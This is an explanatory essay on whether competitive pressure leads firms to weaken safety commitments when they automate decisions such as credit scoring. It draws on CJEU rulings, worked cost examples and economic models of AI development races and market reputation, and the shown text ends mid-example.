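# Whether Competition Erodes Safety Commitments When Firms Automate Decisions

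## What the question means and how a firm decides to automate a decision

Banks, insurers, carmakers and software companies increasingly use computer programs to make decisions that employees or drivers used to make, such as whom to lend to, which treatment to pay for and when to brake. One worry is that competition pushes firms to do this with less testing and human review than they would otherwise want, because testing and review take time and money and a rival may skip them. The usual reply is that customers, courts and regulators punish careless firms, so competition favours careful ones.

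A case from Austria illustrates how a firm hands over a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes the case, in which the court ruled on what explanation the woman could demand. Her credit score was good, according to a legal commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

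On paper, the phone operator made that decision and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied an assessment. The CJEU had already considered this division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), where the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that its clients decided who got a loan. A German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision. From here on, an automated decision system means software that makes a decision about a person or a physical action, or in practice settles it, with little or no human review. Lawmakers sometimes use a broader definition. California's *Government Code section 11546.45.5* includes software that only assists a human decision, if it materially affects people.

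SCHUFA scores people on the assumption that they will behave as others with comparable characteristics have behaved. A learned model works on the same principle. It is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting data, such as the records of past borrowers, rather than from hand-written rules. Nobody can tell by inspecting one of the larger models how it will treat an unusual case, so the firm has to find out by testing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that there are typically too many possible inputs to test them all. The firm therefore has to decide how much testing is enough, based on its judgement and its budget.

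A safety commitment is a firm's stated promise, public or internal, to test, limit, supervise or withhold a system. Examples include a lender's rule that an employee reviews every loan refusal, and the documents in which developers of the most capable AI models describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025, and note that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary.

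Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, revenue, investment or position that a firm expects if rivals move faster or charge less. Because the firm only has to expect the loss, a rival can exert pressure before it has done anything.

An externality is a cost of a firm's decision that falls on people other than the firm and its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a brake fault that led to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars and endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar risk from software. An attacker who compromises an AI agent with access to many systems can cause damage that spreads to the firm's partners and to critical infrastructure. In credit scoring the externality is easy to overlook, because the scoring company's customer is the phone operator or the bank,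 not the person who suffers from a wrong score.

### The firm's calculation

A hypothetical firm handles 100,000 cases a year, such as loan applications. Reviewing a case costs $20 with an employee and $1 with a model, so automation would save the firm $1.9 million a year. But the model would make 2,000 more wrong decisions a year than the employees, and each would do $2,000 of harm, for a total of $4 million. Automation would therefore cause a net loss of $2.1 million a year across everyone affected, including the firm.

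The firm's calculation is different because it counts only the harm it bears through compensation, fines or lost custom. If it bears 10% of the harm ($0.4 million), automation leaves it $1.5 million better off, so it automates. If it bears 60% ($2.4 million), automation leaves it $0.5 million worse off, so it keeps its reviewers. A firm that considers only its own costs automates when *S* > *θH*, where *S* is the saving, *H* the harm and *θ* the share of the harm that the firm bears. With these figures, it automates if its share is below 47.5%.

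A share well below 100% is not unusual. Shavell (2008) gives several reasons in *liability for accidents*, an encyclopedia article on the economics of accident law. Victims may be unable to trace who harmed them, the harm may exceed everything the firm owns, and customers who cannot see a risk will not pay less for the product. If one wrongly refused applicant in ten obtains full compensation and the firm suffers no other loss, its share is 10%.

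The share of the harm that a firm pays for also affects how carefully it checks an AI model it already uses. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this share the deployer's "skin in the game". In their economic model, each firm spends on checking until another dollar of it would save the firm less than a dollar in harm it has to pay for. A firm that pays for only part of the harm therefore checks too little, and its checking falls towards zero as its share does. This shortfall depends on the economic model's assumptions, though. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) lets owners choose how much AI capacity to buy and how closely to verify its work, and finds that they do not necessarily buy too little verification. If the firms face no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare, but if they do, shifting a little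 money from capacity to verification would raise it.

### What a rival changes

Now a rival automates and cuts its price. A firm that adopts the model still saves $1.9 million and still causes $4 million of harm. The firm that bears 10% of the harm would have automated anyway, so the rival takes some of its profit but doesn't change its decision.

Competition can change the decision for the firm that bears 60%. Suppose it expects to lose customers worth $0.8 million a year in profit if it keeps its reviewers, and to retain them if it automates. Automation now brings in $1.9 million plus $0.8 million and costs $2.4 million, a gain of $0.3 million, so the firm automates. The people whom the model gets wrong are no better off, since the $0.8 million is profit that one firm or the other would have earned anyway.

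A price cut by a rival does not by itself explain the $0.8 million loss. Counting the harm it must pay for, this firm spends $25 on a case that the model decides ($1 plus $24) and $20 on a case that an employee decides, so employees are the cheaper way to match a lower price. The loss must depend on something that employees cannot supply, such as an answer within seconds, or on timing, as when a firm short of cash needs the saving this year and the claims arrive in five years. A rival that also paid for 60% of the harm could not stay below $20 a case for long without losing money, but its cost would fall to $5 if it paid for only 10%. A rival that undercuts year after year therefore probably bears less of the harm, or has not yet noticed it.

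A price war can also reduce the share of harm that a firm pays for. Shavell's point about firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause applies more strongly to a firm whose reserves have run down. If thin profits leave it able to pay for only 40% of the harm, which is below the 47.5% threshold, automating is profitable even if no customers leave.

Holding back also achieves less once a rival has gone ahead, because every customer who leaves gets the rival's model anyway. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyzes a related problem, the loss of consumer spending when firms replace workers. A firm that refrains from automating gives up its whole cost saving *s* but still suffers from the spending lost to its rivals' automation. If its own automation would cause a loss *ℓ*, spread across *N* competing firms, it bears only *ℓ*/*N* and automates once that share is smaller than *s*, so restraint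 weakens as the number of competitors grows. The same reasoning would apply to a safety failure that frightens customers away from a whole industry, but not to one whose harm falls on the firm responsible.

The discussion so far concerns competition over price and customers. When being first brings a much larger reward than coming second, competition is a race, and firms also consider speed when deciding whether to automate.

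### Three ways for a commitment to weaken

The firm can also automate and keep some reviewers. Suppose employees review the 20,000 cases in which the model is least certain and catch 1,500 of the 2,000 extra errors. At $20 each, these reviews cost $0.4 million. The table shows the yearly gain or loss compared with having employees decide everything, in millions of dollars.

| | Firm bearing 10% of harm | Firm bearing 60% of harm | Everyone together |
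|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | +1.5 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Model, with employees on 20,000 cases | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

With the reviewers in place, automation is a net benefit when everyone's gains and losses are counted. A firm that bears 60% of the harm would employ them even if it had not promised to. A firm that bears 10% would be $100,000 a year better off without them, so keeping a promise to employ them costs it a dollar a case and prevents $3 million of harm. A financially comfortable firm may well pay that cost. The question of erosion, meaning the weakening of a commitment, is whether a firm under competitive pressure still will.

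The firm can rewrite the commitment so that an employee reviews only the refusals that applicants contest. It can break the commitment by leaving it on its website but moving the reviewers to other work. Or it can follow the wording but spend less time on each review. At a wage of $40 an hour, a half-hour review costs $20, or $400,000 a year for 20,000 cases. If the firm cuts each review to 30 seconds, the yearly cost drops to under $7,000, and an employee still looks at every case.

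Lawmakers have begun to write rules against this last practice. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* counts a review as meaningful only if the reviewer has training and the authority to overturn the decision, considers the primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The law applies from January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports. California's privacy regulator has a similar test. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the power to change the result. Colorado, however, requires firms to offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a firm could argue that it cannot afford a review its rivals do not provide.

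A firm can rewrite a safety commitment without weakening it. It may, for example, replace a test that never caught anything with one that does. To call a change erosion, one has to compare what the firm had to do before with what it has to do afterwards.

### The missing comparison

Askell and colleagues argue that competitive pressure can lead AI companies to invest less in responsible development "than they otherwise would". If competition caused a firm to weaken a commitment, then the same firm, at the same time and with the same model, would have kept it under less competition. This is difficult to establish because nobody can observe what the firm would have done.

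The firm that bears 10% of the harm would have automated without a rival, but an observer could easily attribute its decision to competition. Its rival automates in March, it automates in June, and its managers may even mention the rival when they announce the change. Competition changed the decision only for the firm that bears 60%, but the two firms look alike from outside.

A confounder is something other than competition that could explain the same change in safety. The simplest is ordinary cost-cutting, since a monopolist would also want to save $1.9 million. Another is overconfidence. If managers at the firm that bears 60% of the harm expect 500 extra errors instead of 2,000, they estimate their share at $0.6 million and automate even without competitors. Inexperience can lead to the same mistake if nobody at the firm has run such a system before and learned which failures to look for.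 Weak regulation lowers the share of harm that a firm bears, however many rivals it has. Politics can change what regulators demand, or what a company thinks it should promise publicly, for reasons unrelated to its market.

Competition can itself contribute to overconfidence and weak regulation. Managers hurrying to keep up with rivals may convince themselves that error rates are lower than they are. Governments may keep rules light because companies can move elsewhere, a possibility that Askell and colleagues raise. A researcher who subtracts all the effects of overconfidence and weak regulation may therefore underestimate the effect of competition. Less competition could also make a firm less careful, because a firm without rivals has less to fear from customers who dislike its mistakes.

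Each kind of evidence supplies part of the comparison. In a formal model, a researcher can change the amount of competition and hold everything else fixed, which shows what follows from the assumptions but not whether real firms fit them. Experimenters can randomly assign people or learned models to more and less competitive conditions. This establishes cause and effect within the experiment, but the stakes are far lower than those a lender or carmaker faces. Statistical studies examine real firms and are most convincing where competition changed for reasons unrelated to safety.

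Accident investigators can often obtain internal messages and question staff to learn what managers knew and feared, but they rarely examine firms under equal pressure that had no accident. Published commitments have exact wording and dates, so a rewritten commitment is much easier to find than a review that has shrunk to 30 seconds, regardless of which is more common. Surveys and testimony are the most direct evidence of motive, but respondents and witnesses may find it more comfortable to blame a rival than their own budget.

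## Models of firms racing to be first

Most formal models of competition between AI developers describe a race. In ordinary price competition, a firm that falls behind loses part of its business and can recover it later. In the earlier example, the firm that kept its reviewers expected to lose $0.8 million a year, but it could stop the loss at any time by automating too. A firm that loses a race gets little or nothing, even if it finishes only a month after the winner. A little extra speed can therefore decide who gets the whole prize when two firms are close, but it makes almost no difference when they are far apart.

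### How a close rival reduces safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

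A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and minds losing as much as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the rival. The leader can raise its safety until the rival is indifferent between the two:

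*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

If *D* is larger than *e*, the leader can choose full safety and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses *s* = 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40%. Armstrong and colleagues derive the same formula, and suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

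In this example, the leader gives up most of its safety to make overtaking unattractive to its rival, which never overtakes it. This is why a lead matters so much and why a smaller prize helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by all the firms to donate part of the winnings. If the winner gives away half, and every firm values the donated money at 60% of what it would be worth to the winner, the risk falls from 70% to 52%.

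Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, because real teams don't start with a fixed lead. They then average the risk over all possible draws. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to *µ* = 0.9.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
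|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 10% | 60% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 64% | 75% | 70% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. When capabilities are public, this happens because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams would be in a race by themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in such a race and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

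Their least expected result is that a race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This finding is fragile. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a later model in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely contested race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

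### A prize not worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

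Armstrong and colleagues' calculation for teams without information shows one reason why adding firms to a race can reduce safety. A firm benefits from its spending on safety only if its own AI arrives first. If the firms are equal, each has a one-in-two chance of arriving first in a race of two and a one-in-ten chance in a race of ten. The expected benefit of each firm's spending on safety therefore falls as more firms join.

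Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Once there are more firms than this, the expected payoff to the firm that reaches AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. A made-up example shows how that can be rational. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 300, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The winner then expects 70 from the prize and a loss of 90 from the risk of catastrophe, for a total of −20. A firm that stays out while a rival races expects −90. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 35 − 90 = −55, so it joins, although it would be better off if nobody reached AGI.

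Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, "so they may as well participate". Such a firm has a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone, which may partly explain why some AI executives ask for them.

The loss of 90 appears on both sides of the example's comparison, so a worse catastrophe would not change the firm's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion about the timing of deployment, because the risk term cancels out. This holds only if the firm's own choice does not affect the risk. The firm would stay out if doing so cut the risk from 30% to 10%, because it would then expect to lose 30, compared with 55 if it entered.

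In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical size, but safer when it is below. With few competitors, winning is worth something, so a firm has a reason to invest in safety as well as speed, and more resources let it do more of both. Limiting every developer's access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms.

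Jensen and colleagues study this question for the price of compute, the processing power that developers need for both performance and safety. In their model, performance is *p* = *BX*<sub>p</sub><sup>*β*</sup>, where *X*<sub>p</sub> is the compute used for it. The odds of avoiding a disaster are *s* = *AX*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup>*p*<sup>−*θ*</sup>, where *X*<sub>s</sub> is the compute used for safety. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves, and *A* and *B* are constants.

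If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2<sup>*α*−*θβ*</sup>. With *α* = *β* = 0.5, they fall by 16% if *θ* is 1.5 and rise by 19% if *θ* is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues therefore find that, between identical firms, more expensive compute improves safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. People who disagree about restricting compute would have to measure *θ*, which nobody has done well for advanced AI.

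Subsidizing one firm's compute can reduce safety at first, then improve it as the subsidy grows. A small subsidy may lead the firm to race harder. A subsidy large enough to put it far ahead of its rivals lets it spend on safety instead, and the risk falls towards zero as its compute becomes almost free. The firm is then in a similar position to the leader with a very long lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In both models, the race is safest when only the dominant firm can win, provided that a disaster would harm that firm too.

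### When rivals hold each other back

Firms in the models above choose once. Real firms can watch each other and change course, which makes restraint possible without a regulator. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm's. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate *β*.

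Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. In one candidate, both firms race forever. In the other, called pacing, firms that are tied just above the threshold wait for safety to catch up and then advance at the same speed as safety. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes firms that have gone above the threshold.

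- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.

The lower cutoff is the level of danger below which both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. When both race, each gains from its own extra capability and loses from its rival's, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which sets the cutoff. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up the full return *α* on its own capability without the offsetting benefit of its rival slowing down too.

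With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is constant at 0.75, between the two cutoffs, and the discount rate is 3, pacing together is worth 0.40 times each firm's starting profit rate and racing together is worth 0.36 times that rate, so both firms would rather pace together. But if they start level and only one slows down, the other's AI still rises above the threshold, so the slower firm loses profit and remains in danger. Whether they race depends on what each expects the other to do.

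A firm that expects its rival to pace might still cheat if it could do so unseen. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. In the example, breaking the pace earns 0.36 if the rival finds out at once, because both then race. A longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead, which raises its payoff towards 0.44. Once the delay exceeds about 0.27 of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, the payoff passes 0.40 and pacing breaks down.

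When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing whatever the delay, and when it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at any delay. But with any delay, racing together is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard. Secrecy therefore makes restraint less secure, and both firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their internal models.

The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest arises because teams and firms use information differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how much safety to give up, because no team can respond to another's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm paces because it knows that its rival would notice if it stopped. AI developers release models repeatedly and react to each other's releases,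 so Fudenberg and Koh's model probably describes them better, at least until one of them gains a decisive lead.

Pacing also has to start early enough. If safety research is far behind, the leading firm keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and leave the firm exposed to disaster in the meantime. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

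### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Firms might also develop quickly because they are impatient, or because they ignore the danger to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these motives from the desire to beat rivals. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their compute among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but also leaves companies running dangerous systems for longer.

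Gan asks how large a reduction in danger would persuade a company to accept another month of delay. Danger is measured as the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, so a 1% reduction means that the sum falls by 0.01. Companies under a common rule would accept the month for 0.25%, which compensates them for getting their profits later. A racing company demands about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points compensate for the later profits, 0.50 arise because the company ignores the losses that its speed inflicts on the other two companies, and 7.5 come from the chance of winning a commercial prize that would otherwise go to a rival.

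| | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for speed first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If the companies instead start by counting the harm their own research does to rivals, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the reward for speed afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the motives multiply each other, as a company that ignores most of the danger finds every reward for speed more tempting.

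The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgement rather than a measurement. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their compute into capability research, then adjusts the importance of arriving early until the model produces that figure. The 7.5% is therefore the part that impatience and disregard for others do not explain. It shows that those two could not produce so fast a race by themselves, but it is not evidence that companies are racing that fast.

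If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, so disregard for others explains more than the contest does. If the probability is below about 11.8%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the assumed race is not an equilibrium, however large the reward for speed. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5 to 10%. The relevant figure should be higher because those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, but the model may still be near the point where its central calculation fails. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone.

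In the model, if every company raised the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the racers would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would fall to 4%. A company can thus fully keep a promise about how much compute goes to safety and still lose much of the benefit by moving faster.

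A promise by one company to slow down works little better. If only that company adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that a company that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small.

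### What carries over to a lender or an insurer

All these models assume that getting ahead brings a large reward, that a disaster would hit every competitor, and that safety makes a firm slower or less competitive. Each of these assumptions is debatable for AI developers, and all three fit a bank or a health insurer less well.

The models assume that the first firm to finish wins a dominant prize, which is not true for most lenders and insurers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated even for AGI. The results are sensitive to this assumption. When Gan halves the effect of an early arrival on a company's odds, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. A lender that automates six months after its rival can still offer the same loan to the next applicant. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, its enmity (*e*) is low, and with *e* =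 0.1 a lead of only 0.1 is enough for full safety. Speed matters more if borrowers take the first offer they receive, or if an early start gives a lender data that others can't obtain. An insurer usually has until the next renewal to match a competitor.

Bova and colleagues point out that Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs imply a disaster that affects all firms equally, as it might if governments responded by banning the technology. If a disaster instead ruined only the firm that caused it and left the whole prize to its rival, the rival would have a reason to wait, because it would also gain if the leader failed. Staying behind would then be worth (1 − *e*)*s* + (1 − *s*) to the rival. Setting this equal to *s* − *D* gives *s* = (1 + *D*)/(1 + *e*). With a lead of *D* = 0.3, the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 35% at *e* = 1, and from 40% to 13% at *e* = 0.5.

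A lender whose model fails usually loses customers to other lenders, so a lender that doesn't race has no reason to expect its competitors' mistakes to hurt it. The argument for racing towards a prize of negative value therefore doesn't apply to lenders, except when many of them buy the same scoring system from one company and it has a fault.

But the race models also assume that the winner loses its entire prize if there is a disaster, which makes their predictions too optimistic for lenders and insurers. A firm that pays for 10% of the harm it causes faces less pressure from rivals than any developer in these models, but it also has much less to fear from its own failure.

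**Safety and development speed.** Safety need not slow development, even at an AI company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that takes compute for safety research from customer service instead of capability research. The lab reaches each level of capability on the same dates, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Because its customers get less service, the lab faces the pressures of price competition more than those of a race.

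Safety is sometimes part of what customers buy. Jensen and colleagues note that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that performs well but isn't safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality, so fierce competition should produce considerable safety against many kinds of accidents. It argues that firms neglect mainly catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading AI firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

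Testing and human review cost a lender time and money, so this assumption partly holds. But the lender has its own reason to prevent some errors. If it approves someone who can't repay, it loses the money, unless it has sold the loan. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses only the profit on that loan, while the applicant may lose a home or a business. Competition therefore gives the lender a stronger motive to check for bad loans than for unfair refusals.

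An insurer's position is different again, because a wrongly denied claim can save it money. When it reviews denials, it pays for the reviewer's time and for any treatment it then has to cover. It would therefore have a motive to cut those reviews even without competitors, unless patients appeal, regulators intervene or customers leave.

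## Models of markets that reward or punish safety

Lenders and insurers deal with many of the same customers for years, so they can lose business by treating them badly. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, conclude that when no court enforces a firm's promises, the threat of losing business keeps the firm honest only if the firm expects to earn more from its customers' future trust than it would gain by cheating them once.

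### Profit as a reason to keep promises

Suppose customers can't tell good quality from bad before they buy, but they all learn the truth afterwards and never return to a firm that cheated. Klein and Leffler show that a firm will then always cheat if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because the future sales it loses would have earned it no profit. Customers therefore get high quality only if they pay more than it costs to produce.

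Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1983, gives a formula for the extra amount. A firm charges a price *p* in each period. Good quality costs it *c*, and the lowest quality it can supply costs *c*<sub>0</sub>. If it stays honest, it earns *p* − *c* in every period, which is worth (1 + *r*)/*r* times that amount today at an interest rate of *r*. If it cheats, it earns *p* − *c*<sub>0</sub> once and then closes. It stays honest if

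(1 + *r*)/*r* × (*p* − *c*) ≥ *p* − *c*<sub>0</sub>, which simplifies to *p* − *c* ≥ *r*(*c* − *c*<sub>0</sub>).

In other words, its profit in each period must at least equal the interest on what it would save by cheating.

The firm in the earlier example could save almost $0.4 million a year by cutting its promised reviews to 30 seconds each. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of $40,000 a year is enough to keep it from cheating if customers are sure to find out within a year. But they may take longer, because some attributes, such as safety features, are hard to detect even after purchase, as Shapiro notes. If customers have a probability *d* of discovering the cheating in a given year, the firm needs a yearly profit of *r*(*c* − *c*<sub>0</sub>)/*d*.

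| Chance per year that customers find out | Yearly profit needed | Profit needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40,000 | $0.40 |
| 10% | $400,000 | $4 |
| 5% | $800,000 | $8 |
| 1% | $4 million | $40 |

Strong competition can break this condition by reducing profit. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a firm that earns $1 million a year keeps its promise. If a price war then halves its profit, it does better by cheating. A firm that may soon go bankrupt needs a larger profit to stay honest, because it gives less weight to future customers. Klein and Leffler describe the extreme case, where everybody knows when the firm will close. It will cheat in its last period, so customers refuse to pay for high quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period.

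A large number of competitors doesn't necessarily have this effect. New firms can enter freely in both models, yet the price stays above cost because customers realise that a firm charging less would cheat, and refuse to buy from it. Newcomers instead use up the expected profit in building a reputation. In Shapiro's model, they sell good products at a loss until they have proved themselves. In Klein and Leffler's, they spend money on signs, shop fittings, advertising and the like, which would lose their value if the firm cheated and customers left.

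Automation can weaken this protection, because customers can recognise a suspiciously low price only if they know what honest service costs to provide. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that customers usually don't know this, since a firm's higher price may reflect either a larger margin or lower efficiency. If a learned model reduces the cost of a decision from $20 to $1, borrowers can't easily tell whether a cheap loan comes from a lender that uses the model well or from one that has stopped checking it.

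### How cost-cutting spreads

Klein and Leffler assume that managers care only about money. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes instead that owners are willing to pay for ethical conduct, and finds that competition can still make them give it up. Shleifer also assumes that people buy more ethical behaviour as they get richer, as they do with most goods. When a rival cuts its costs by unethical means, prices fall, which reduces the ethical owner's income and therefore the amount the owner will pay to behave well.

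For the firm that bears 10% of the harm, keeping its reviewers costs $100,000 a year. That is 5% of a $2 million profit but half of a $200,000 profit. An owner who cares equally about the applicants in both cases could accept the first loss and refuse the second.

Shleifer applies the argument to child labour, corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings and commercial activities at universities. Corruption spreads this way only when it lowers a firm's costs. An importer who bribes an official to charge less duty can undercut honest rivals, but one who pays the full duty and a bribe on top can't. By the same reasoning, price competition should push firms to use unchecked models only where checking costs them more than it saves.

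Some economists expect markets to solve such problems in the long run because customers and investors will turn against the firms responsible. Shleifer finds this unconvincing because honest firms may not survive long enough to benefit. Moral appeals work best on organisations with money to spare, such as Nike or the richest universities. Regulation often fails too, especially where the state is weak.

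Shleifer is nevertheless optimistic, because competition also produces innovation and growth. Richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, as customers and through law enforcement, and their moral views tend to become more inclusive. This may well be true over several decades, but it doesn't help a lender deciding this year whether to keep its reviewers.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim that competition erodes morality. In their model, intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge actions by their consequences. Thin margins make a precaution harder to afford, but they also reduce the profit a firm loses with each customer the precaution drives away. However, they find that intense competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations. If they are right,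 the safety commitments most at risk are those that go well beyond what other firms do.

### Who suffers and who can see it

Reputation protects people best when those who suffer from bad decisions are also the firm's customers and can see what went wrong. For example, when a bank's fraud-detection model blocks a genuine card payment, the customer notices immediately and can switch banks, so competition should make the bank more careful. Customers in Rogerson (1983), *Reputation and Product Quality*, judge quality imperfectly even after using a product, but better firms still end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

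Customers have trouble detecting rare failures. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in a million cases, almost every customer will have the same experience as with a safe model. Competition should therefore lead a firm that adopts a learned model to fix the model's common, visible errors but do much less about rare ones.

**Harm that the buyer can't see.** A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Medical treatment, car repairs and financial advice are typical examples, because the seller also tells the buyer what they need. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard model of such a market. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only small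 problems. A buyer who doesn't go to an expert gets 1.6.

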